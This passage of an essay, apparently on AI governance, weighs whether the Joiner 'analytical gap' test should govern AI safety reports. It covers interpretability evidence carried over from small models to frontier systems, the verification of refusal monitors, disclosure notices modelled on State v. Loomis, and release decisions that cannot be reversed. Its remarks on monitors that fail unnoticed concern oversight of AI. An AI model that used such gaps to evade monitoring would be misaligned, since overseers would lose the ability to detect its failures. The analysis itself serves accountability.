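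Desai also warns that customers may mistake a favourable report on a few safeguards for an endorsement of the whole system, which would be another analytical gap. Confirming that the refusal monitor runs as documented does not show that it would catch a failure. To find that out, an auditor would need to switch off components in the frontier system, or at least watch the developer do it. An auditor with only documents could still notice that the safety report cites a study of a different model.

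### Objections to using the test outside court

Judges exclude weak expert opinions largely to protect jurors, but safety reports are read by regulators such as the AI Office, which can employ specialists, ask follow-up questions and give a weak result little weight. Such readers would lose information if they ignored a finding from an open model.

This is a good objection to excluding evidence, but specialists need an explanation as much as anyone does. Company directors, customers and legislators also read these reports, and many of them know no more about sparse autoencoders than a juror would. It therefore seems best to keep Joiner's question about how and why a result carries over, but not to exclude evidence that lacks an explanation.

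In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a proprietary risk-assessment program, when sentencing offenders. It required a written notice with the scores, stating that they rely on data about groups and that no study had validated the program on Wisconsin's population. A safety report could carry a similar notice, naming the studied model and stating that nobody has repeated the experiment on the frontier system. Cen and colleagues object that the court recognised the risks without giving defendants the access they needed to check whether those risks affected their own cases. Readers of a safety report would likewise learn about the gap from the notice, but the notice would not help close it.

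Another objection is that safety decisions are easier to revise than verdicts. A developer can release a system to a few customers, watch what happens, and add safeguards or withdraw it, so it could reasonably start with weaker evidence than a court would require. The EU code partly supports this because it requires monitoring after release. If a developer has listed the conditions under which its justification fails, everyone knows what to watch for.

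But revising a decision depends on noticing that it was wrong, which is difficult if the fault is in the monitor. Some decisions also cannot be undone. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall every copy. Decisions that are harder to reverse should need stronger evidence, and publishing the weights of a highly capable model should need the strongest.

The test could also discourage research. If readers dismiss every result from a small model because of an analytical gap, researchers may stop doing such studies, and outsiders have little else to study. In principle this shouldn't happen, because the test applies to claims, not experiments. The Joiner decision did not stop researchers from doing mouse studies, and a researcher who claims only to have found a circuit in GPT-2 small has no gap to justify. But funders and journalists care more about frontier systems, so a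 researcher who limits a claim to the small model may get less funding and attention.

A burden of proof that applies only to claims rewards developers for staying silent, because publishing interpretability results in a system card exposes them to criticism. The EU code deals with this by barring signatories from releasing a model without giving the AI Office a justification. Where developers have no such duty, their customers and investors can still ask for a justification, and treat a refusal as a reason for doubt if the developer could have run the experiment itself.
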